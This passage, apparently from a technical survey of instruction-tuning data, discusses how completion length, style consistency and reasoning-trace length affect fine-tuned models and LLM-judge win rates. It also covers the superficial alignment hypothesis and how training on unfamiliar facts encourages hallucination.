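| Open Assistant | 212.5 | 58.1% | 43.3% | 15.0% |
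| ShareGPT | 357.8 | 70.5% | 49.3% | 27.0% |

The three datasets with the longest completions have the three highest win rates. Across all twelve, the correlation between average completion length and win rate is about 0.91, so someone could have predicted most of the win-rate ranking before any training just by counting tokens. The knowledge and math scores follow a different order. Flan V2 produced the best MMLU score and the worst win rate, and CoT did far better than the others at math but had a win rate of 6%.

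Wang and colleagues also looked at the trained models' own answers. The average number of different tokens in an answer correlated with the win rate at 0.96. They doubted that GPT-4 was judging answers by token count alone, but the correlation can't show whether it was, because thorough answers and padded ones both use more different words. The longest completions also tended to come from the strongest source models, and the datasets differ in their instructions.

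Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca share their instructions, but their answers differ in both length and content. The large gain in win rate and the small one on MMLU could come from a judge that rewards length, or from a better source model that improved the student's explanations without adding to its factual knowledge. Telling these causes apart requires an experiment that varies length while keeping the source model fixed.

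### The thousand longest answers

*Long Is More for Alignment* comes close to such an experiment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They compared this model with models trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, on LIMA's 1,000 human-written examples, and on 1,000 Alpaca examples that a model had rated highly.

The last of these rivals follows *AlpaGasus*, in which ChatGPT rated the accuracy of every Alpaca answer from 0 to 5. *AlpaGasus* trained models on the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 preferred these models to ones trained on the full data and to ones trained on 9,000 random examples. Three people also compared the filtered and full-data 13B models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. On MMLU, though, the models trained on the full data scored higher, by 2.1 points at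 7B and 1.8 at 13B.

Selecting by rating and selecting by length produce almost entirely different sets of examples. Most of the 1,000 longest answers had an accuracy score of 3.5, well below the threshold. Yet the model trained on them beat all three rivals when GPT-4 judged answers to 1,030 new instructions. It won 46.3% of its comparisons with LIMA and lost 28.3%. Using Google's PaLM 2 as a second judge gave the same result. Training on the longest answers also won with Mistral 7B as the base model, but lost to LIMA with Llama 2 13B.

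With PaLM 2 as the judge, a model fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers beat one fine-tuned on 1,000 random Alpaca answers in 72.1% of comparisons and lost in 9.9%. The margin was much smaller on Evol-Instruct, with 39.7% wins and 31.2% losses. ChatGPT wrote the Evol-Instruct answers, and a random one is already longer and better than a random Alpaca answer, so there is less to gain from picking the longest.

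In the human study, people compared answers from the longest-answers model and the model trained on all of Alpaca, on 100 instructions. They were told to ignore length, and the longest-answers model won 71.0% of 425 judgments. Unlike the comparisons with LIMA and the rated examples, this one involved different training settings. The small sets had 15 passes of training with a context limit of 2,048 tokens, whereas the full set had three passes with a limit of 512 and twice the learning rate. The result may therefore reflect the settings as well as the data. Scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, suggest that the settings made little difference. Training on 1,000 random examples gave a score of 3.74, the same as training on all 52,000, and training on the longest 1,000 gave 3.96.

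#### Does the judges' taste for length explain it?

The researchers ran several controls and say they have "conclusive" evidence that length bias in the judges doesn't explain their results, but some of the controls are much stronger than others.

In the first test, the rival models could not end an answer before the 150th token. This made their answers about as long as those of the longest-answers model, but both judges still preferred the longest-answers model. However, a model that has to keep writing after it has finished will mostly add filler. The test therefore rules out that the judges were simply counting tokens, but they may still have been rewarding additional detail.

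Using prompts to bring answer lengths closer together gave a fairer comparison. A Mistral model trained on all of Alpaca averaged 197 tokens when asked for a set number of paragraphs, compared with 184 for the model trained on the longest answers. Asking the longest-answers model to be brief reduced its average to 158 tokens, compared with 143 for the model trained on highly rated examples. The longest-answers model won both comparisons. But none of the prompts worked on Llama 2 7B, the base model for the main results.

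The third control raised the limit on generated text from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The average answer from the best Llama 2 7B model grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, while its win rate fell from 7.88% to 7.83%. The higher limit changed only the answers that had reached the old one. At around four characters per token, the growth means that at least roughly one answer in twelve hadn't ended after 2,048 tokens. Most of these were probably stuck in repetition, so lengthening them doesn't show how length affects a judge's view of normal answers.

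The comparison with LIMA is more persuasive. LIMA's training answers are more than twice as long as the 1,000 longest from Alpaca, yet the judges preferred the student trained on Alpaca, and the two students wrote answers of similar length. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the 1,000 longest answers to improve their style and structure. The student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 3.16% to 6.00% even though its answers became slightly shorter, so something other than length clearly matters to the judge.

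Length may still have had an effect. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares each model with GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger opponent than text-davinci-003, so its win rates are far lower than Wang and colleagues'. On this test, the Llama 2 7B model trained on all of Alpaca scored 2.74%. The one trained on the longest answers scored 3.16%, a difference of about three of the 805 questions, and its answers were three times as long. With Llama 2 13B, the model trained on the longest answers scored 4.80%, slightly below the 4.87% of the model trained on highly rated examples, whose answers were half as long. On multiple-choice tests, which don't use a judge, the models trained on the longest answers did about as well as those trained on highly rated examples, and the models trained on LIMA did better than both.

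The results rule out the explanation that judges simply reward extra words, but they don't show how much of the advantage would remain if the answers were equally long. They also establish sorting by length as a baseline that anyone proposing a more sophisticated way to select data should include, since it takes almost no computation.

The same experiments show that training length predicts output length only roughly. The 1,000 longest answers in Evol-Instruct are more than twice as long as LIMA's, but the student's answers were only 28.9% longer. Output length also depends on the base model. After training on the same 1,000 Alpaca answers, Llama 2 7B averaged 1,810 characters on AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama 2 13B averaged 1,104 and Mistral 7B averaged 937. Some of Llama 2 7B's extra length comes from answers that never ended.

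### Correcting win rates for length

A judge's preference for longer answers can be strong enough to change how models rank. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the benchmark's instructions either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose. The prompt alone moved the score by 41 points, which is also the gap between Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca.

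Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. In simplified notation, the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ on instruction $x$ is

$$
P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\!\left(a_m + b_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + c_m\, \gamma_x\right)
$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient $a_m$ stands for the model's general strength and $b_m$ for how much length sways the judge. The last term allows for instructions that are harder or easier, with $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty and $c_m$ for how it affects this model. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence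 counts for much less than the first.

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Fit the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction, using all the models on the leaderboard together.
2. Fit $a_m$, $b_m$ and $c_m$ for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the older scores.
3. Set $\Delta_x$ to zero, which removes the length term, and average the remaining probabilities over the 805 instructions.

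Suppose a model has $a_m = 0$ and $b_m = 1$, and the instruction is of average difficulty ($\gamma_x = 0$). If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ and the predicted win rate is about 68%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is 50%, so the model's whole advantage on this instruction came from length.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for verbose ones. An older version of GPT-4, whose normal answers were short, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places on the leaderboard. The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

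The correction has two limits that matter particularly for fine-tuned models. First, it adjusts only for length. Dubois and colleagues point out that judges may also favour lists and their own outputs, and that the regression could include terms for these. Second, it can remove credit that a longer answer earned by explaining more, which a reader may want to count. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates the win rate into "desirability", such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in an answer. Length affects the second.

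The corrected figure is also an extrapolation when a model's answers are nearly always shorter or longer than the baseline's, because the regression is then fitted to few cases of equal length. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters, while those of a typical Alpaca model average about 400 to 600.

Someone could still exploit the correction by cutting all but a model's good answers to a few characters. The regression would then count the losses as an effect of length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of $b_m$ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. A paper on fine-tuning should therefore give the raw win rate, the corrected win rate and the average answer length. *Long Is More for Alignment* gives the raw win rate and the average length.

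Correcting for length doesn't show whether the extra detail in an answer is true. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) found that models trained on longer answers write longer answers, and that this can lead them to make things up. After training on LIMA, Llama 2 7B often began with correct facts and then invented others to reach the expected length. When the researchers retrained the model on LIMA answers shortened by GPT-4, it invented less and scored higher for factuality and helpfulness, though its answers had less depth. A suitable length therefore depends partly on how much the base model knows.

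### The length of reasoning traces

Much recent training data consists of reasoning traces, in which the source model works through a problem at length before giving the final answer. Software can check the answers to most of these problems, so researchers can study length without a judge's preferences affecting the results.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) holds the questions fixed and varies the length of the responses. The researchers collected ten responses to each question in S1, a set of 1,000 reasoning problems, and built three training sets from the shortest, the longest and a random response. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct did best when trained on the shortest. Its average over several math benchmarks was 2.8% higher in relative terms than with random responses, and it used fewer tokens. Training on the longest responses made the model's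 output longer but no more accurate. The gain is small and comes from only 1,000 examples, and the short responses may also have been more direct. Still, the result shows that the advantage of long answers in Alpaca doesn't carry over to reasoning data.

Rewriting traces to be shorter has the opposite effect on accuracy. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two source models, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B. Two other models then compressed the traces to 9–21% of their original length. The table shows accuracy after full fine-tuning on the original traces and on those compressed by Llama 3.3 70B.

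| Student | Qwen traces, original | Qwen traces, compressed | gpt-oss traces, original | gpt-oss traces, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 53.2% | 48.1% | 57.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.6% | 83.4% | 86.6% | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 81.5% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 77.6% |

Students trained on the original traces were more accurate in every configuration, but those trained on compressed traces wrote outputs 3 to 19 times shorter. The cause of the accuracy gap is not clear. Every run made one pass over its data, so the compressed runs trained on 12% to 30% as many tokens. The compressed traces also reflected the habits of a second writer.

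Based on the table, length itself doesn't seem to help. The original gpt-oss traces are roughly half as long as the Qwen ones, and the students trained on them did as well or better in every row. Students seem to lose nothing when the source model reasons concisely, but they do worse when a rewrite removes steps. Part of the difference comes from the evaluation, which stopped each answer at 8,192 tokens. Students trained on original traces hit that limit on 0.6% to 15.4% of questions, with the highest rates among the smaller students trained on Qwen traces.

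To test whether the effect of compressing the traces came only from training on fewer tokens, Griot and colleagues cut the original Qwen traces to the same number of tokens as the compressed ones and kept the final answer. Llama 3.1 8B did substantially worse with the cut traces than with the compressed ones, while the 9B and 20B students scored similarly with both. Training loss was lower on the cut traces, even where accuracy was worse. Training loss therefore can't be used to rank datasets whose completions differ in length or form.

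Cutting reasoning short can do more harm than leaving it out. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained student models to carry out tasks on websites, using passages of reasoning that averaged 1,011 characters. The student completed 41.5% of the test tasks after training on whole passages, 33.6% after training without reasoning, 31.0% with each passage cut at 500 characters, and 26.8% with each cut at 250. The researchers suggest that the student learned to stop mid-thought. If a tenth of a dataset exceeds the context limit, it would be better to raise the limit or drop those examples than to let the software cut them.

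Removing the reasoning doesn't reliably make the student brief. When Griot and colleagues trained on final answers alone with full fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B wrote two-token outputs and was right 18% of the time. Qwen3.5 9B, trained on the same short completions, ran to the 8,192-token limit on 99.9% of questions. With LoRA, the Qwen model reached 78.1% accuracy, against 86.2% with the original traces. Under full fine-tuning, the length of the training completions would have predicted Llama's short outputs but not Qwen's long ones, so the student's output lengths need checking after training, along with the share of its answers that never end.

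A single target length may be the wrong aim. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) mixed full reasoning traces with bare answers according to the difficulty of the question, and the student learned to adjust how much it reasoned. One median for such a dataset would describe neither the traces nor the bare answers, so lengths need to be reported separately for easy and hard questions.

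## Separating style from knowledge

A student also picks up habits other than length, and judges reward some of those too. In the autumn example, the opening "Sure!" is style and the fact that leaves lose chlorophyll is knowledge. The training loss treats both kinds of token alike. A student can copy an opening from a few examples, but whether it can acquire facts and skills the same way is one of the main disputes about instruction tuning.

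### Putting style into numbers

A short script can count the most visible stylistic habits. It can find the share of completions that begin with each of the most common three-word openings. If one opening covers more than half of the dataset, the student will probably use it every time under greedy decoding. The script can also count the completions that contain headings, and those with at least one line that starts with a hyphen, an asterisk, or a number and a full stop. Finally, it can count stock phrases such as "Overall" and "I hope this helps" in the last sentence of each completion.

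These shares depend on the requests as well as the writer, since anyone asked for ten baby names will write a list. It's best to compare completions within one kind of task, or across datasets that share their instructions, such as Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca.

*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) sorts such habits into two features. The first is linguistic form, or how an answer is put together regardless of its content. The paper describes it with six measures that researchers use to identify authors: the type-token ratio (different words divided by total words), the variety of function words, a readability score, average sentence length, and the frequency of punctuation and of layout marks such as bullet points.

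The second feature is instructional surprisal, or how unexpected an answer is given the instruction. Asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 Turbo reliably suggests merge sort or quicksort, while people sometimes suggest something obscure. Li and colleagues measure this with perplexity, here under Llama 3 8B:

$$
\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)
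$$

where $x$ is the instruction and $y$ an answer of $n$ tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A dataset is consistent when these measures vary little from one answer to the next, so the figure to report is their standard deviation.

Type-token ratio and perplexity both depend on more than style. The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer because words start to repeat, so its spread partly reflects the spread in length. Perplexity rises with unusual phrasing, but also with rare facts and mistakes.

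### Does a consistent style help?

Li and colleagues tested this by pairing the same instructions with three kinds of answer. People wrote the first kind, which came from Stack Exchange for coding questions and LIMA for general ones. A chat model produced the second by rewriting the human answers, keeping the content but changing the form. The chat model wrote the third without seeing the human answers. After filtering, 944 coding examples and 407 general ones remained.

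The two steps change different features. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the coding answers, the standard deviation of the type-token ratio fell from 24.2 to 8.2, while that of perplexity stayed at 0.33. On the general questions, rewriting barely changed the spread in perplexity, but having the model write its own answers reduced it from 1.53 to 0.64.

The researchers then trained CodeLlama 7B on the coding sets and Llama 3 8B on the general ones. The correctness ratings in the table come from GPT-4 Turbo, which rated a sample of the training answers. The coding score is the share of programs that passed their tests on the first attempt. The win rate is measured against GPT-4 Turbo and corrected for length, with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

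| Training answers | Coding: correctness | Coding: score | General: correctness | General: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.70 | 26.6% | 4.14 | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewritten | 3.70 | 29.8% | 4.00 | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, its own | 3.45 | 31.0% | 4.16 | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, rewritten | 3.54 | 29.8% | 4.11 | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, its own | 2.71 | 30.9% | 4.22 | 6.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, rewritten | 2.68 | 26.6% | 3.89 | 3.8% |
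| Llama 2 13B, its own | 1.70 | 26.4% | 3.48 | 6.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that when quality is similar, more consistent answers make better training data. Their results fit this conclusion, but each step changes more than consistency. The models' own answers were also more predictable on average, and the model used to measure perplexity, Llama 3 8B, was also the student on the general questions. The gain may therefore come from how well the answers suited the student. A cleaner test would keep average perplexity fixed and change only its spread.

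The results for Llama 2 13B's answers depend on the evaluation. These answers had the lowest correctness ratings in both fields. In coding, where software ran the programs, training on them gave no advantage over training on human answers. On the general questions, where a model judged the results, training on them worked about as well as training on the much better answers from Llama 2 70B. A student model can apparently gain a higher judged win rate from its style even when its training data contain more errors.

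The researchers also built a ranking model that scores answers for consistency and quality, so that a developer can keep only the best. They used it to select 5,000 of the 320,000 examples behind the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 7B. Training on those 5,000 gave a win rate of 5.64%, compared with 3.86% for the released model trained on the full set, though the training settings may also have differed. The method suits datasets whose answers come from many writers. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had written all the answers, it beat simpler selection methods by only one to three points, so it is of little use on a dataset like Alpaca.

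### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers could bring open models close to ChatGPT, as many developers believed in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with some 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord.

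About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. More training data hardly changed the ratings, while a larger base model improved them. The trends were the same when GPT-4 judged the answers.

But on every benchmark of factual knowledge, coding and math that the researchers used, the students trained on the main dataset did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, LLaMA 13B scored 20% before this training and 15% after it. ChatGPT scored 31%.

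Training on a narrow task worked much better than training on the broad data. LLaMA 13B scored 27% after training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions. For summarising news articles, the score rose from 27.3 to 30.7 with the broad data and to 33.6 with ChatGPT's summaries of other texts.

#### Why the raters missed the gap

The student models had learned what a ChatGPT answer looks like. To measure this, Gudibande and colleagues compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to each prompt to estimate how closely a perfect copy would match.

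| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

One prompt asked how actor-critic, a method in reinforcement learning, improves on an older method called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the student both gave an overview, a numbered list and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right. The student wrote that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when in its standard form it has no critic. A rater would need to know the subject or look it up to notice the error. The study also left out coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't reliably check the answers,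 which removed a kind of question where errors would have been easier to establish.

Benchmark scores also depend on style. Natural Questions counts an answer as right only if it matches the expected text exactly, so a student model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose marks for correct answers. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks caused some of the falls in score. Similarly, some of the gain from the 6,000 targeted examples may have come from learning to give short answers, with the facts already in the base model.

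#### What later work changed

Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks would take a far larger and more varied dataset, and they doubted it was worth the effort. Developers have since made that effort. OpenThoughts 3, for example, is more than 60 times the size of the largest training set in Gudibande and colleagues' study and consists of worked reasoning instead of general conversation.

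In experiments by Griot and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly far more often after training on full reasoning traces than after training on final answers alone. Part of that gap may be because training on final answers alone made the model worse, by teaching it not to reason at all.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. Across several sizes of Llama and Mistral models, performance on specific tasks kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. The 2023 result therefore still holds for modest amounts of general chat data, which change a model's manner far more than its abilities, but it isn't a general limit on training with model-written answers.

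### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that fine-tuning mostly teaches style has a name and a standard statement, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis makes two claims and draws a consequence from them:

1. A model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining.
2. Later training teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use with users.
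3. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the consequence by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and having people compare its answers with other models' on 300 prompts. The raters judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons and at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a 65B model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated half of them excellent and six as failures.

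A thousand examples can't contain the facts needed for 300 unrelated prompts, so those facts must have come from pretraining. That supports the first claim for this kind of request, but it doesn't show that more data couldn't add knowledge or skill. Preference ratings are a poor way to test this, as the crowd workers' judgments of ChatGPT's imitators showed. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that success with a few examples shows that simple methods work up to a point, but not how much of the change they account for.

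#### Evidence from individual tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence by comparing a tuned model with its own base, token by token:

1. The tuned model answers a request with greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the base model receives the request and the answer so far, and ranks every possible next token.
3. The researchers note where the tuned model's choice falls in that ranking.

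"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 requests. Given the same preceding text, the chat model's token was the base model's most likely token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and warnings. The two models differed most near the start of an answer. Results were similar for Vicuna and an instruction-tuned Mistral model.

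Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without training. They gave base models a fixed prompt with general instructions and three example exchanges in the style of an assistant. On their tests, the prompted base models matched or beat some tuned models, including Mistral 7B Instruct.

The token counts are easy to overinterpret. At every position, the base model sees the tuned model's answer up to that point, so one "Thank" at the start can make the next forty words predictable. If positions were independent, a base model writing alone would make the same ten consecutive choices as the tuned model only about 8% of the time, since $0.777^{10} \approx 0.08$. The counts also give each token equal weight, even though a single token may determine whether a calculation gives 6.4 or 6.8, and therefore whether the answer is right.

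#### Making the hypothesis precise

Part of the disagreement comes from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the hypothesis doesn't define. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measure of how much information it takes to adapt a model:

$$
C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}
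$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use the model weights $\theta$. The program might contain compressed training examples, a small set of new weights or a prompt, so results from all three methods can be compared on one scale. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that scores at least $\delta$ is an upper limit on it.

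For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But reaching a base model's best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes, while a model that had been through later training needed far less. On this account, whether adaptation is superficial depends on the task and the score required. This account also fits the results of Raghavendra and colleagues, which, according to *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), show style levelling off after as few as 100 examples while reasoning keeps improving.

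### Training on answers alone

If a base model already has the ability to answer requests, instruction tuning might work even without the instructions. An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested this in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. Their method, Response Tuning, removes the user's turn from every training example and trains the student on the answer alone. At test time the student received instructions as usual, although its fine-tuning had never paired an instruction with an answer.

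They used the answers from Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA. Their Alpaca file was the hosted cleaned copy, whose answers they credit to GPT-4. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the Alpaca answers alone, human evaluators rated 91% of its answers excellent, against 97% after ordinary instruction tuning. The evaluators rated 95% of the untuned model's answers unacceptable. When people compared the two tuned models directly, they called about 80% of the pairs a tie. GPT-4, which could not call a tie, preferred the answers-only model 39% of the time.

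An and colleagues found that models trained on answers alone chose a format that suited the request less often than models trained on both instructions and answers. Their grade-school math scores also fell further, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 55.7% untuned, 51.0% after instruction tuning on Alpaca and 43.6% after training on answers alone. Neither kind of tuning improved the model's average over six benchmarks, as the hypothesis would predict for general chat data.

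In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) independently found the same effect. They trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA's answers alone, and it won 43.3% of comparisons with a model trained on both the instructions and the answers (50% would mean equal quality). The untuned base model won 2.4%. The result was almost the same for OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining.

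They also found that the instructions matter so little partly because the base Llama model could already match answers to requests. Given an instruction, it assigned a higher probability to the proper answer than to an answer for some other instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. But the base model assigned an even higher probability to some other kind of text, such as a continuation of the user's list.

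#### A model trained only on poems

Hewitt and colleagues then removed the suitable answers as well, by training on a single narrow task.

| Training data for Llama 2 7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Grade-school math solutions | 23.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poems, but its table of results has that figure for math.)

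The training style showed up most on requests similar to the training data. The model trained on 571 poems, for example, answered a question about the names of the US states in ordinary prose. Small traces of the style did appear on other requests. The math solutions used for training all ended with four hash signs and a number, and the model trained on them often ended unrelated answers the same way. Only the chess model kept its training style whatever the request, responding with chess games.

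The researchers got a similar result without any training by writing three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities as it writes. The first makes the end marker more likely as the answer grows, the second raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 particular tokens throughout, and the third penalises tokens that have already appeared. Each rule gives a token a score $r$, and the software multiplies the token's probability by $e^r$ before rescaling the total to 1. A score of 4 therefore raises a token's probability about 55-fold relative to that of a token with a score of 0. With all three rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10% and 16%.

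A student that answers requests after training is weak evidence that its data were good, since training on poems can produce much the same change. Beating the untuned base model therefore shows little. A more informative baseline is the same student trained on the answers alone or on an unrelated task. Suitable completions clearly do add something, since the poem model still lost about three comparisons in four.

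### Detailed answers and missing facts

Style and knowledge are hard to separate when the style requires stating facts. Suppose a dataset has many short biographies of little-known people, and every one gives a year of birth and none marks it as unknown. The student model has no information about these people beyond the context, which narrows the year to a range of 50. For a new name, it minimizes the expected loss by giving each of those years a probability of 2%. It also learns to always state a year, so it will be right about once in 50 times.

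Gudibande and colleagues make this argument in general terms and credit it to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, among others. If the source model knows much more than the student, its answers train the student to guess. They suggest that it may even be better not to imitate a stronger model. Raghavendra and colleagues found that suitable later training can help a model learn new knowledge and use it to answer multi-step questions, so unfamiliar facts aren't always wasted. The risk of teaching a model to guess is greatest when the dataset states each fact only once but repeats the same style thousands of times.

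The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues supports this account. Llama 2 7B hallucinated less after training on shortened LIMA answers. Four experts compared this model with one trained on the full answers. On subjects where the model already had good knowledge, the full answers could make it more thorough without making it less accurate, so the extra detail did harm only where the model lacked knowledge.

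They also traced where the invented material came from. Experts marked the false or unhelpful phrases in the students' answers, and a text search found about 72% of those phrases in the training data. Some of these matches may be due to chance, and the same search on correct phrases would show how many. So the experts read the matching training examples, and for 87% of 1,000 marked phrases they found one about a related idea. With LoRA, the figure was 14%. For example, when asked for the longest and shortest words in English, one student gave an answer that used material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Judging whether two ideas are related is partly subjective, but the pattern suggests that a true statement in the training data can become a false one in an answer.

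#### Completions that are false

False completions are a separate problem. In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) built a dataset that pairs each question with a true answer with sound reasoning and a false answer with faulty reasoning, so the share of false answers can be set at any level. That share strongly affected benchmark scores, especially on tests of knowledge. Student models trained on false answers also gave false answers to questions they could answer correctly before training. They had learned to answer wrongly as a habit, just as a model might learn to open with "Sure".

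Further training on clean data didn't fully repair the damage. The preprint of *Unveiling Imitation Learning* describes recovery as possible but incomplete, while the published version calls the damage "verging on irreversible". Errors did much less harm in the experiment by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, but only about 8% of their examples contained errors. The two studies also used different models and kinds of error.

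Checking a dataset requires taking a sample of completions that contain names, dates or figures and testing whether each statement is true and whether the student model already knows it. A developer can estimate what the student knows by asking the untuned model the underlying question several times, with a few examples in the prompt to show the format. True statements that the student never gets right are candidates for shortening.

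### When a small constraint spoils the answer

A learned style may also affect how well a model can use what it knows. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven instruction-tuned models 40 questions that call for a full explanation, then added a trivial rule such as avoiding commas or the word "the". When GPT-4o compared the answers side by side, its comprehensiveness ratings fell by between 17% and 48%, depending on the model. The drop was no smaller for larger models, with Llama 3.3 70B losing 35% and Llama 3.1 8B losing 26%.

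The constrained answers were shorter and left out content. In a check on three of the models, they kept only about half of the original factual claims. Ten human evaluators also found that the answers lost more information than readability. Just telling Qwen 2.5 7B to leave out opening pleasantries cut its average answer from 448 words to 113.

The models still had the knowledge. When they answered freely first and then rewrote the answer to follow the rule, the rewrite kept 59% to 96% of the original length. A model's internal state before it wrote the first token also predicted much of the variation in answer length, so the shift to a brief answer seems to happen as soon as the model processes the rule.

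An evaluation can easily miss this. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measured drop was 3.5% when a judge scored answers one at a time and 23% when the same judge compared them in pairs.

The base versions of three of the models showed no consistent loss, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning ties a model's competence to a narrow set of templates. One weakness of the comparison is that a base model may not follow the rule, and its answers are less thorough to begin with. The comparison also can't show which part of the later training caused the loss. The tuned models are finished models that went through several stages of training on different data, often including training on preferences, and the study didn't vary the stages or the data.

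The finding raises a question about the advice to make completions uniform. Li and colleagues measured the benefits of a consistent style on ordinary requests, where the student can use that style freely. To test whether consistency also has drawbacks, someone could train two copies of the same base model on equally good answers, one copy on answers that share a single opening and layout and the other on answers that vary in both, and then compare the copies when the common opening is forbidden.

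## Measuring how varied the completions are

Testing whether uniform completions do harm requires measuring how uniform they are. People who call a dataset diverse may mean that its instructions vary, that its completions vary across the whole dataset, or that the source model gives varied completions to the same instruction.

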